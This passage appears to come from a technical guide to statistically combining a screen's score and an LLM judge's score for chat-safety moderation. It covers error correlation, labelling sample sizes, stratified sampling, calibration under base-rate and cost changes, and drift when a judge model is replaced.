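A chat service can't use this measure, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so it has to count how often both scorers are wrong. Kohli (2026) did this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and each pair had labels from 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The best single model matched or beat the majority vote on all three datasets. Hard items, on which most judges would struggle, explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

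Combining scores can still help when errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged labels for online shopping. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

The errors of two scorers may be less correlated when one is much stronger than the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the small ones 34%, and with such unequal error rates the correlation can't exceed about 0.49. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy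 of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3% on 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, but on another dataset three leading models alone did better than the mixed group.

Giving the screen a different kind of input from the judge may also reduce the overlap in their mistakes. Anthropic's probe uses Claude's internal activations. On testers' attempts to get harmful answers, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe's scores and those of their small external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers. The lower correlation could partly reflect a difference in accuracy, but it is consistent with how well the probe and classifier performed in combination. Jev and the judges, by contrast, use the same texts and criteria. A screen that uses information the judge doesn't have, such as activations or an account's history, is therefore a more promising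 complement to the judge than another model that reads the same conversation.

### Where shared mistakes come from

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists shared training data, architectures and prompts as causes of overlapping mistakes. It also allows the overlap to differ between classes, for example because one kind of content triggers refusals in several models.

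A team can create overlap in mistakes by training the screen on the judge's verdicts, which is cheaper than paying people to label thousands of conversations. The screen then learns the judge's systematic mistakes as if they were correct. It may still average out the judge's random mistakes, because those have no consistent pattern to learn, so its score can still be useful. Perplexity's released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Luna, to label artificial examples for the Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't tell how many examples Sol labeled or how much of the overlap this caused.

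Errors in the human labels can make two scorers look as if they share mistakes when both are right. One dialogue criterion was whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact. For 18 replies no fact was supplied, but the human raters marked all 18 as meeting the criterion. Jev rejected 16 of them, and each language model rejected 12 or 13. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect. On the panels with several raters per pair, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on pairs the raters disagreed on. Disagreement can't explain the results on the health panel, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases.

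Wrong labels distort the measured overlap between the scorers' errors most when positives are rare. Suppose the two scorers are independent within each class, but 50 of 10,000 conversations labelled harmless are really harmful. With cutoffs of 2, both scorers will flag about 13 of the 10,000, when independence would predict about 6. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of their labels barely changed the average error correlation, but that was because their judges were wrong more than a third of the time. A service with few positives should ask people to review the conversations on which both scorers disagree with the label before concluding that the scorers make the same mistakes.

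### A test for added value

The first step is to count errors separately for each label. The table shows the service's expected results when both cutoffs are 2 and the within-class correlation is 0.5.

| Label | Both wrong | Only the screen wrong | Only the judge wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 418 | 273 | 82 | 346 |
| Harmless (10,000) | 41 | 187 | 187 | 5 |

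The "only the judge wrong" column contains the mistakes that the screen could help correct. There are 82 such harmful conversations, and independent scorers would have had 154. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a formula for the overlap within a class, which is equivalent to

share both get wrong − share the screen gets wrong × share the judge gets wrong.

For the harmful conversations this is 0.418 − 0.691 × 0.500, or about 0.07. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two error rates gives a correlation of 0.31 for the harmful conversations and 0.16 for the harmless ones. Both are well below 0.5 because reducing a score to a yes-or-no verdict discards most of its information. Error correlations such as Kohli's 0.39 therefore can't be compared with the within-class correlations of scores in the earlier table.

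The counts can show overlap, but not whether the screen's score is worth using. To test that, the service fits one rule to the judge's score alone and another to both scores, then compares them on the same new labels, using the measure it cares about. These labels must come from people, because labels from the judge would make all its mistakes look correct. The service can then resample the test conversations many times, recalculating the difference each time, to see how much of the gain could be due to chance.

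At a correlation of 0.5, the screen raises the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.929, a difference probably too small to detect with a few hundred labels.

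## How many labels are needed, and for which items?

When positives are rare, the size of a labelled set is a poor guide to what it can detect, because the chat service can learn about harmful conversations only from the few in the set. If the service labels 1,000 conversations at random, it should expect about 20 harmful ones, but could easily get 12 or 28 by chance.

Suppose a rule flags 16 of 20 harmful conversations. Its measured recall is 80%, with a standard error of

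√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 200 positives the standard error falls below 3 points, but finding 200 positives at random takes about 10,000 labels. The harmless side is much easier. With 980 harmless conversations, the judge's false positive rate of 2.3% already has a standard error of only half a point.

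*Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for medical research, mentions a suggested minimum of 100 positives and 100 negatives for testing a model. The chat service would need to label about 5,000 randomly chosen conversations to reach that minimum, and almost all of them would be harmless conversations beyond the 100 it needed.

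### Positives for each number learned

The old rule of thumb for fitting a logistic regression is 10 positives per predictor. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that put the figure at 5 to 20, depending on how strong and how correlated the predictors are. The table applies the rule of 10 to the chat service.

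| Rule | Weights to learn | Positives | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on standardised scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One weight, for ranking only | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| Logistic rule (two weights and an intercept) | 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Logistic rule with squares and a product | 5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Isotonic curves or trees | Not fixed | No simple count | No simple count |

Isotonic regression fits a step function, and the number of steps can grow with the labels to at most one more than the number of positives. It also gives a probability of 0 to every score below the lowest-scoring positive. With 20 positives, those scores would typically cover about a third of the service's traffic, including about 60 harmful conversations. Trees divide the positives among their branches, so each branch may contain only two or three. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations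 for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, warn that methods such as random forests may need substantially more data than regression.

Newer guidance replaces the rule of 10 with formulae, which Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, tested by simulation. One formula limits overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)).

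p is the number of weights, and R² measures how much the scores explain. S is the target *calibration slope*, usually 0.9. A slope of 0.9 means the real log-odds rise by 0.9 for each rise of 1.0 that the model predicts. Another formula gives the number of labels needed to limit the average error in the predicted probabilities.

For the invented service, with uncorrelated scores, R² is about 0.10. The overfitting formula then gives 176 labels, including three or four positives. The other formula gives about 10,600 labels if the average error has to be a tenth of the base rate, or 0.2 percentage points. Neither number is reliable. In the simulations, the overfitting formula was too low for strong models, by at least half when the AUC was 0.90, and the service's rule has an AUC of 0.96. The other formula was somewhat too high for strong models, and the simulations didn't include base rates below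 10%.

The two answers are so far apart because ranking needs far fewer positives than accurate probabilities do. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the uncertainty for a single case before collecting any data. Applied to the invented service with 1,000 random labels, the method gives a weight of 1.5 (standard error 0.32) for the screen and 2.0 (standard error 0.34) for the judge. The screen's share of the total weight is 0.43, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.54. Any share in that interval keeps at least 95% of the best separation, so 20 positives are nearly enough for a review queue.

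These labels are not enough for automatic blocking. The conversation that scored 1.8 on the screen and 2.5 on the judge has an estimated 0.66 probability of harm, but the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.84. With 10,000 labels, it narrows to between 0.59 and 0.73. Both intervals use a large-sample approximation, which understates the uncertainty when there are only 20 positives.

How precise a probability has to be depends on the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts foot ulcers from three yes-or-no predictors, with a base rate of 5.9%. The standard formulae give a minimum of 453 people, 27 of them with ulcers, which is enough if doctors treat everyone with a risk above 6%. If the threshold were 20%, about 1,224 people would be better, because with 453 the model could too easily estimate a risk above 20% for a group whose true risk is 13%. Narrow intervals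 for every patient would require 9,126 people.

All these calculations are designed to meet a target on average, so a team's single sample can still fall well short of it. The risk is greatest for rules with few weights, because their recommended samples are small. In the 2024 simulations, 21% of models with four predictors were badly overfitted, compared with 8% of models with 22 predictors. Shamsutdinova and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a sample size that reaches the target with high probability, such as 80%. Few teams do even the simpler calculation. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that 73% of 94 medical studies had used too little data.

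### Choosing conversations by their screen score

The service can find more positives with the same 1,000 labels by choosing which conversations to label. Suppose it labels 500 conversations from the 5% that the screen scores highest and 500 from the rest. This is a *stratified sample*, and each of the two groups is a *stratum*.

| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
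|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 83 | 10 | 830 |
| Rest | 95,000 | 500 | 6 | 190 | 1,140 |

The sample contains about 89 positives instead of 20. To estimate totals for all the traffic, the service uses *inverse-probability weights*. A conversation in the top 5% had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it counts as 10 conversations, while one from the rest had a 1 in 190 chance and counts as 190. The estimated total is 1,970 positives, close to the true 2,000.

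Most of that total comes from six positive conversations in the lower stratum, each of which adds 190 to the estimate, compared with 10 for each positive in the upper stratum. With six lower positives, the screen's top 5% appears to contain 42% of all harmful conversations. That share would appear to be 59% with three lower positives and 30% with ten. Chance alone would produce three or fewer, or ten or more, in over a fifth of such samples.

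This design is slightly worse than a random sample for estimating the total, with a standard error of about 480 conversations compared with 440. If the service mainly needs the total, it should label about 150 conversations from the top and 850 from the rest, which reduces the error to about 390. If it has a judge's score for every conversation, it can reduce the error to about 320 by labeling 500 from the top 5% by combined score and 500 from the rest, because fewer harmful conversations are left in the other 95%.

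The extra positives are most useful for fitting the rule. As in a cascade, selecting conversations by the screen's score alone doesn't change the correct rule, so an ordinary unweighted regression gives the right coefficients if the log-odds follow a straight line. Applying the weights of 10 and 190 would discard most of the benefit, because by a standard approximation the 89 positives would then provide only about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones.

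It is sensible to fit the rule without the weights, then use the weights when measuring recall, the AUC or the number of harmful conversations. If the weighted and unweighted fits differ by more than chance can explain, the straight line is probably wrong somewhere.

### When people label only what the system flags

Many teams already have thousands of labels from reviewing flagged items. Those labels are cheap and contain a high proportion of positives, but they don't include the positives that the system missed. If reviewers read only conversations that score 2 or more on the screen, they will see 617 harmful ones. The screen's recall on the labelled data will be 100%, because it flagged every labelled positive, but its true recall is 31%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because only patients who test positive have their diagnosis checked.

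Labeling only flagged conversations restricts the range of the screen's scores, which makes the screen's fitted weight imprecise. The weight also describes only those conversations, and using it on others assumes that the same linear relationship holds below the cutoff.

Labels selected by something outside the rule can mislead even within the range they cover. Suppose 1,000 of the harmful conversations are openly abusive and 1,000 are subtle. The screen flags 50% of the abusive ones and 12% of the subtle ones, so its overall recall is 31%. If the labels come from user complaints, and users report half of the abusive conversations but only 5% of the subtle ones, the labelled set has 500 abusive positives and 50 subtle ones. The screen's recall on this set is 47%, so a fitted rule will probably give the screen too much weight.

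The remedy is to label a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged. Even if reviewers check 300 conversations from outside the screen's top 5% and find no harm, the harm rate there could plausibly be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 950 missed cases in 95,000 conversations.

### Wrong labels and borrowed ones

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when positives are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless conversations as harmful and miss 10% of the harmful ones. In the upper stratum, they would record about 78 positives, four of them wrong. In the lower stratum, they would record about ten, almost half of them wrong. Each wrong positive in the lower stratum has a weight of 190, so together they would add more than 900 false positives to the estimated total of harmful conversations.

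The service should therefore have a second person check every positive from the lower stratum, which takes only about ten extra readings. False positives left in the training data also make harm look less dependent on the scores than it is, which shrinks the fitted weights towards 0.

Some disagreement between raters remains even after a second reading. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft method for matching a judge's scores to human ratings, reports how well people agreed with each other. Pairs of experts rating news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.63. For the overall quality of chatbot dialogues, the correlation between pairs of raters was only 0.07. More dialogue labels of that kind would mostly add noise. Before collecting more labels, a team with such low agreement should check whether its raters understand the question the same way.

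Using the judge's verdicts as labels avoids paying reviewers, but it makes the fitting circular. If a label is "harmful" whenever the judge scores 2 or more, the judge's score predicts the labels perfectly and the regression gives the screen no useful weight. In the invented service, 3,230 conversations would be labeled harmful when only 1,000 should be. The screen's recall would appear to be 11% instead of 31%, because it would be penalized for not flagging the judge's false alarms.

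Using another model's verdicts as labels is less obviously circular than using the judge's own, but the judge still gets credit for any mistakes the two models share. Labels from reviewers who see the judge's verdict before making their own may have a similar problem. It is safer to use the judge to suggest which conversations people should label.

### Two studies of label efficiency

In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) tested a way of choosing which examples to label at Amazon. They used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to answer yes-or-no questions about products, such as whether an item was a bicycle part, and calibrated its confidence separately on 12 tasks. They first calibrated the model using labels from similar tasks. When this changed an example's score a lot, they suspected the original score was wrong and labelled more examples like that one.

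The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the calibration method that did best with 100 labels. This method adjusts both the scale and the level of the model's scores.

| Labels per task | Chosen at random | Stratified by suspected error | Sampled in proportion to suspected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
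| 100 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

Without calibration the gap was 0.070, so calibrating with ten labels widened it, however the researchers chose them. A hundred labels reduced the gap by 40% when chosen at random and by 46% with the best method. The number of labels mattered much more than how they were chosen. The best method's advantage over random choice at 100 labels, 0.004, is small compared with the variation between tasks, and neither of the special methods was consistently best.

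Between 40% and 60% of the products in each task were positives, so 100 labels included roughly 50 positives. The chat service would need about 2,500 random labels to find that many. It has more to gain from choosing which examples to label than Amazon did, mainly because choosing by score also finds positives.

Kola and colleagues claim that their method typically needs 100 to 500 human labels. A judge reads each item once and scores several qualities, such as accuracy and coherence, and a small model learns how to combine those scores. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.74 on the news summaries, and accuracy in predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred rose from 78% to 86%.

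The researchers also trained the small model on part of the data. For summaries, a fifth of the training data, about 250 labels, gave a correlation of 0.78 on a different measure, compared with 0.81 for all of it. For preferences, a fifth of the data, about 400 labels, gave an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.75 with half the data and 0.82 with all of it. The claim that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit is therefore true for summaries but not for preferences, even though nearly half of the preference labels were positive.

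The number of inputs may explain part of the difficulty. On the same preferences, a shorter list of qualities gave an AUC of 0.92, though accuracy fell to 76%. Platt scaling on a single input, the difference between the two answers' overall scores, gave an AUC of 0.88. Isotonic regression on the same input gave only 0.50. The researchers don't explain this, but it would happen if the fit assumed the wrong direction and mapped every difference to the same value.

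Results from 100 labels can also depend heavily on which 100 items are labeled. On five text classification tasks, the average F1 score was 0.91 over three random samples and 0.88 over ten. For tweet sentiment, it fell from 0.84 to 0.78. A team normally has only one sample, so it can't tell whether that sample gave unusually good results.

### Is the fitted rule better than equal weights?

The *bootstrap*, a resampling method, can test whether the screen adds anything to the judge. It can also show how much the fitted weights might vary from one sample to another.

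1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled conversations, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. In a stratified sample, draw separately within each stratum. Keep closely related conversations together.
2. Fit the rule again and record its weights.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for each weight.
4. For the gain, take the fitted rule and equal weights, apply both to the same test conversations and record the difference in performance. Resample the test conversations 2,000 times to get an interval for that difference.

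Comparing both rules on the same resampled conversations matters because a sample with unusually easy positives makes both look better. However, if the sample from the lower stratum contained no positives, every bootstrap resample of it would also contain none, and the interval would understate the uncertainty about the conversations on which the service has the least information.

The same resamples can correct overconfidence. Pavlou and colleagues' 2024 paper describes fitting the model to each resample, measuring its calibration slope on the original data and averaging the slopes. If the average is 0.9, the team multiplies all the weights by 0.9 and adjusts the intercept to restore the correct base rate. These changes don't affect the ranking.

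Suppose the invented service's test set contains 100 randomly chosen positives, and the measure is the share of harmful conversations that rank in the top 5,000. The service already has scores for all its traffic, so it knows each rule's cutoff and needs labels only to find the positives. The table shows roughly what it should expect.

| Comparison | True gain from the best weights | Typical 95% interval | Positives for the interval to exclude zero about half the time |
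|---|---|---|---|
| With 0.7 and 0.3 | 10.7 points | 3 to 18 points | 50 |
| With equal weights | 0.7 points | −3 to 4 points | 2,600 |

A modest test set can show that the copied weights are a mistake, but showing that the best weights beat equal ones would take more than the 2,000 positives in all the service's traffic.

If the interval for the gain over equal weights includes zero, the team should look at how wide it is. An interval from −3 to 4 points means fitting the weights could find at most about 80 more of the 2,000 harmful conversations. If that is too few to matter, the team should use equal weights on standardised scores and use its remaining labels to set the threshold and calibrate the probabilities. If the interval runs from −10 to 15 points, the test is inconclusive. Equal weights, or perhaps fitted weights pulled most of the way towards them, are still safer for now, but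 the team should collect more positives before deciding.

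## Does a fitted rule hold when the base rate, the costs or the judge change?

A fitted rule is based on labels from one period, with its own mix of conversations and its own versions of the screen and the judge. If harm later becomes more or less common, only the rule's intercept needs to change, provided that scores within each class keep the same distribution. If the service revises how serious it considers each kind of error, only the threshold needs to change. If users start to write differently or a provider replaces the judge, the weights may be wrong.

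### A new base rate

Suppose the chat service fits its rule on a balanced sample, half harmful and half harmless, and then uses it on traffic that is 2% harmful. If scores within each class keep the same distribution, their likelihood ratios stay the same too, and a move from base rate π₀ to π₁ only replaces one set of prior odds with another:

new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀)) + ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)).

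In the balanced sample the prior odds are 1, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 and a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 2% the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the odds of harm are 9/49 and the probability is 0.16. Correcting for the base rate subtracts 3.89 from every conversation's log-odds, so the weights and the ranking don't change.

Without the intercept correction, the rule would flag many more harmless conversations. With uncorrelated scores and a threshold of 10%, the corrected rule flags about 2,640 harmless conversations and 1,430 harmful ones, while the uncorrected rule flags about 34,800 harmless conversations and 1,970 harmful ones. A fixed-weight score has no intercept, so a service that uses such a score has to move its threshold instead.

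The service may be able to estimate the new base rate without new labels. If the judge flags a share T of harmful conversations, a share F of harmless ones and a share q of all traffic, then

base rate = (q − F) / (T − F).

With a cutoff of 2, the invented judge flags about 3,230 of 100,000 conversations. If that number rose to 4,180, the formula would give a base rate of 4%. But the same rise would occur if harm stayed at 2% and F went from 2.3% to 3.2%, so the service should use labels to check which one changed before it acts.

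Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared this formula with calibrated scores on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where people preferred answer A about half the time. The calibrated scores put A's overall share 0.14 too low when A won only 30% of the pairs used for calibration, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. A judge with no skill would have been off by about 0.2. The formula's average error stayed below 0.007 with either calibration sample. When the calibration sample was representative, however, the formula was less precise, with a typical error of 0.032 against 0.009 for the calibrated scores.

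### New costs

Let C_fp be the cost of flagging a harmless conversation and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging a conversation with probability p of harm has an expected cost of C_fp × (1 − p), and clearing it has an expected cost of C_fn × p. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.09. If the service later decides the ratio is three, the threshold becomes 0.25. As long as the probabilities are calibrated, the service can make this change without new labels or refitting. In a cascade, both edges of the band move. A team that chose its weights by searching for the lowest total cost has to repeat the search, because the old costs helped determine the weights.

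Costs and base rates matter just as much when a team uses a moderator's yes-or-no verdicts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks, each with about 200 items, half of them harmful. His formula for the average cost per item is

(1 − base rate) × false alarm rate + base rate × cost of a miss × miss rate,

where a false alarm costs 1. The table applies it to the error rates he reports for three of the models, and adds two policies that need no model at all. The figures are costs per 100 items.

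| Moderator | 2% harmful, miss costs 1 | 2% harmful, miss costs 10 | 50% harmful, miss costs 1 | 50% harmful, miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 10.7 | 20.4 | 32.0 | 275.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.4 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.8 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| Flag nothing | 2.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 |
| Flag everything | 98.0 | 98.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

OLMo misses 54% of harmful items but raises few false alarms, so it has the lowest cost of the six when harm is rare and the cost of a miss is low. Gemma has the lowest cost of the six only when harm is common and the cost of a miss is high. Hu correctly concludes that no single moderator is best everywhere, but the last two rows of the table also show that, in three of the four columns, one of the policies without a model has a cost no higher than that of the best of these three models. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu included only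 for reference, does better in the second column, at 10.6, because it flags only 5.7% of harmless items.

The models do badly because their verdicts use a built-in threshold that suits neither the base rate nor the costs. A team with access to the judge's probabilities can move the threshold, and should usually try that before paying for another model.

### A new kind of conversation

The base-rate correction works only if harmful conversations still look the way they did before. Error rates can change greatly when the material changes. In Hu's results, OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm, but only 16% in a benchmark of short prompts that test for excessive caution. If the chat service's extra harm came from a new scam that the screen had not been trained on, both the screen's weight and the intercept would be wrong.

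Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment tests whether a calibration carries over to new material. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models, and had five systems answer each one: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a system designed to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged all the answers. GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted scores, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

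The researchers fitted an isotonic regression from the judge's scores to GPT-5's, using answers from the ordinary Llama system. With trusted scores for 5% of the prompts, about 250 labels, the calibrated averages ranked 99% of system pairs correctly. This cost a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 score everything.

The 99% comes from the largest sample. Across all the sample sizes and label shares tested, the best version of the method averaged 94.4%, compared with 90.9% for the raw judge. That version also adjusted for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers. Isotonic regression on the score alone reached 91.8%, so most of the gain in ranking came from the length adjustment. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system, which should have been easy to rank.

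Calibration made a much bigger difference to the averages themselves. In 50 repeated runs, the 95% intervals around the raw judge's averages never contained GPT-5's average. The raw averages had a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger sample only narrowed the intervals around the wrong number. Calibration reduced the error to about 0.02. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained GPT-5's average only 15% to 52% of the time. The researchers raised this to about 95% by refitting the curve in every bootstrap resample and adding back the average error on the labelled items.

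To check whether the calibration carries over, Landesberg and Narayan take some trusted labels from each new system, subtract the calibrated score from each label and test whether the average difference is zero. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. Three of the four new systems passed. The fourth, a deliberately bad one, failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. It still ranked last, but its average score was not a usable estimate of its quality. A team can add the average difference to the scores as an intercept correction, although Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate or to report no average.

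The chat service could run the same audit every month or for each group of users, but it would need more labels. With a base rate of 2% and 200 random labels, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the rule's average could be wrong by 1 percentage point, half the base rate, and still pass. Errors can also cancel out and leave the average difference near zero, for example when the probabilities are too high for one kind of conversation and too low for another.

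### A new judge

A service that uses its judge through a provider's API can't keep the same version forever. OpenAI's current list of retirements gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which supplied the labels in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get only two weeks. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, the list shows three months between notice and shutdown.

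A replacement judge may use the scale quite differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models.

| Version change | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
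| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |

Every model's grades correlated with the human grades at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that checked only the correlation would hardly have noticed these changes. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and changes in how the platform runs them could account for part of the differences.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found a larger shift between two versions of an LLM judge of machine learning papers. On the same 183 papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. On another 57 papers the gap was 44 points, but the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73. Two runs of a single version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94, so the order changed too, but much less than the verdicts. Guo also told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted. Opus 5.5 still rated 12% acceptable,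 and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. The final decisions on these papers aren't out yet, so we don't know which version is closer to them.

New judges aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models on several hundred research proposals and found three different problems:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Recalibration could correct most of the difference in the average.
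- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Every recalibration they tried did worse than leaving the scores alone.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Recalibration can't restore differences that the scores no longer contain.

If the chat service switched to a judge like Mistral Small 3.2, the screen would determine almost the whole order, whatever the weights.

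Changing a judge's prompt can disrupt a fitted rule as much as changing its model. In Hu's tests, models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone. Swapping the letters cut the share of harmful items OLMo missed in one benchmark from 80% to 2%, but raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions changed the main direction of a model's errors in only one of 12 tests, while swapping the letters changed it in four.

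### Fixed and fitted weights after a change

One argument for fixed weights is that 0.7 and 0.3 don't go out of date the way a fitted rule does. For the invented service, with uncorrelated scores, the table compares the combined separation if the service keeps its old weights with what it could get by refitting.

| Change | Old fitted weights | Equal weights | 0.7 and 0.3 | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
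| None | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Screen's separation falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.06 |
| Judge's separation falls from 2.0 to 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| Judge's scores spread twice as widely | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

The old fitted weights are the best of the three when the screen gets worse, though slightly worse than the judge alone, which has a separation of 2.0. They are the worst of the three when the judge gets worse, because they give the judge the most weight. In the last row, the new judge is no better than the old one, but its scores are more spread out, which gives it more influence. The copied weights improve from 2.17 to 2.44 as an accidental result.

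A stale fitted rule can do more harm through its probabilities. If the judge's separation falls to 1.0, the conversation that scores 1.8 on the screen and 2.5 on the judge still gets a probability of 0.66 instead of the correct 0.42, so a service that blocks at 0.5 would wrongly block it. But the service can check probabilities against what reviewers find. If a rule gives 1,000 conversations an average probability of 2%, about 20 should be harmful, so if reviewers find 40, something has changed. The service can't check a weighted score of 0.74 this way because it isn't a probability, so errors can go unnoticed for months.

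Fitted weights therefore suit a service that keeps collecting labels. A team that fits a rule once and never revisits it gains little over equal weights on standardised scores, and it then relies on probabilities that nobody is checking.

### An order of repair

Before changing the rule, the service should find out whether the scorers or the conversations changed. It can do this by regularly rescoring a few hundred old labelled conversations. If their scores change, a scorer has changed. If their scores stay the same but the probabilities are wrong on new traffic, the conversations have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to distinguish these cases, and deliberately creates judge drift by switching to a smaller model or by telling the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt.

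Rescoring a few items is enough to detect a large change. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays, graded by both versions, were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays. If only the judge has changed, the old labels are still correct, so the service can rescore the labelled conversations with the new judge and refit without paying for new labels.

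Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it goes live. They would reject it if it gives more than half the items the same score or barely separates good items from bad. If its ranking agrees with the old judge's less than either judge agrees with itself on a second run, they would rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of items cross the threshold, they would recalibrate. They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so another team should treat them as a starting point.

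For a judge that passes, or for conversations that have changed, the repair can go from the cheapest correction to the most expensive:

1. Check calibration on fresh labels. Compare the number of harmful conversations with the number the rule predicts, overall and separately for low, middle and high probabilities. If they agree within sampling error, change nothing.
2. Refit the intercept. Keep the weights and add one constant to all the log-odds.
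3. Refit the scale. Fit new log-odds = a + k × old log-odds. A k below 1 means that the rule has become overconfident.
4. Refit the weights, with a penalty that pulls them towards the old ones if there are few positives.

Suppose harm in the invented service doubles to 4% and nothing else changes. The old rule's probabilities then add up to about 2,800 harmful conversations in 100,000, but the true number is 4,000. A thousand fresh random labels would contain about 40 positives. Refitting only the intercept on those thousand labels should give a correction of about +0.71 with a standard error of 0.22, precise enough to be useful. Estimating three numbers from the same labels would be much less precise.

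Sunkavalli's essay results support starting with a single added constant. Without any correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Adding a constant estimated from ten human-graded essays reduced it to 167, and estimating the constant from a hundred reduced it to 160. Correcting the scale as well gave 154, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. A more flexible curve gave 178, worse than the constant alone. Even after the best correction, most of the error remained because the judges disagreed with people about individual essays.

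Gemma 4 is a reason not to always follow that order. When a new judge changes which items score highest, refitting the intercept or the scale can't restore the ranking, so the service should refit the weights first. It should also start with the weights if it only needs a review queue, because refitting the intercept, or the scale with a positive k, leaves every conversation in the same position in the queue.
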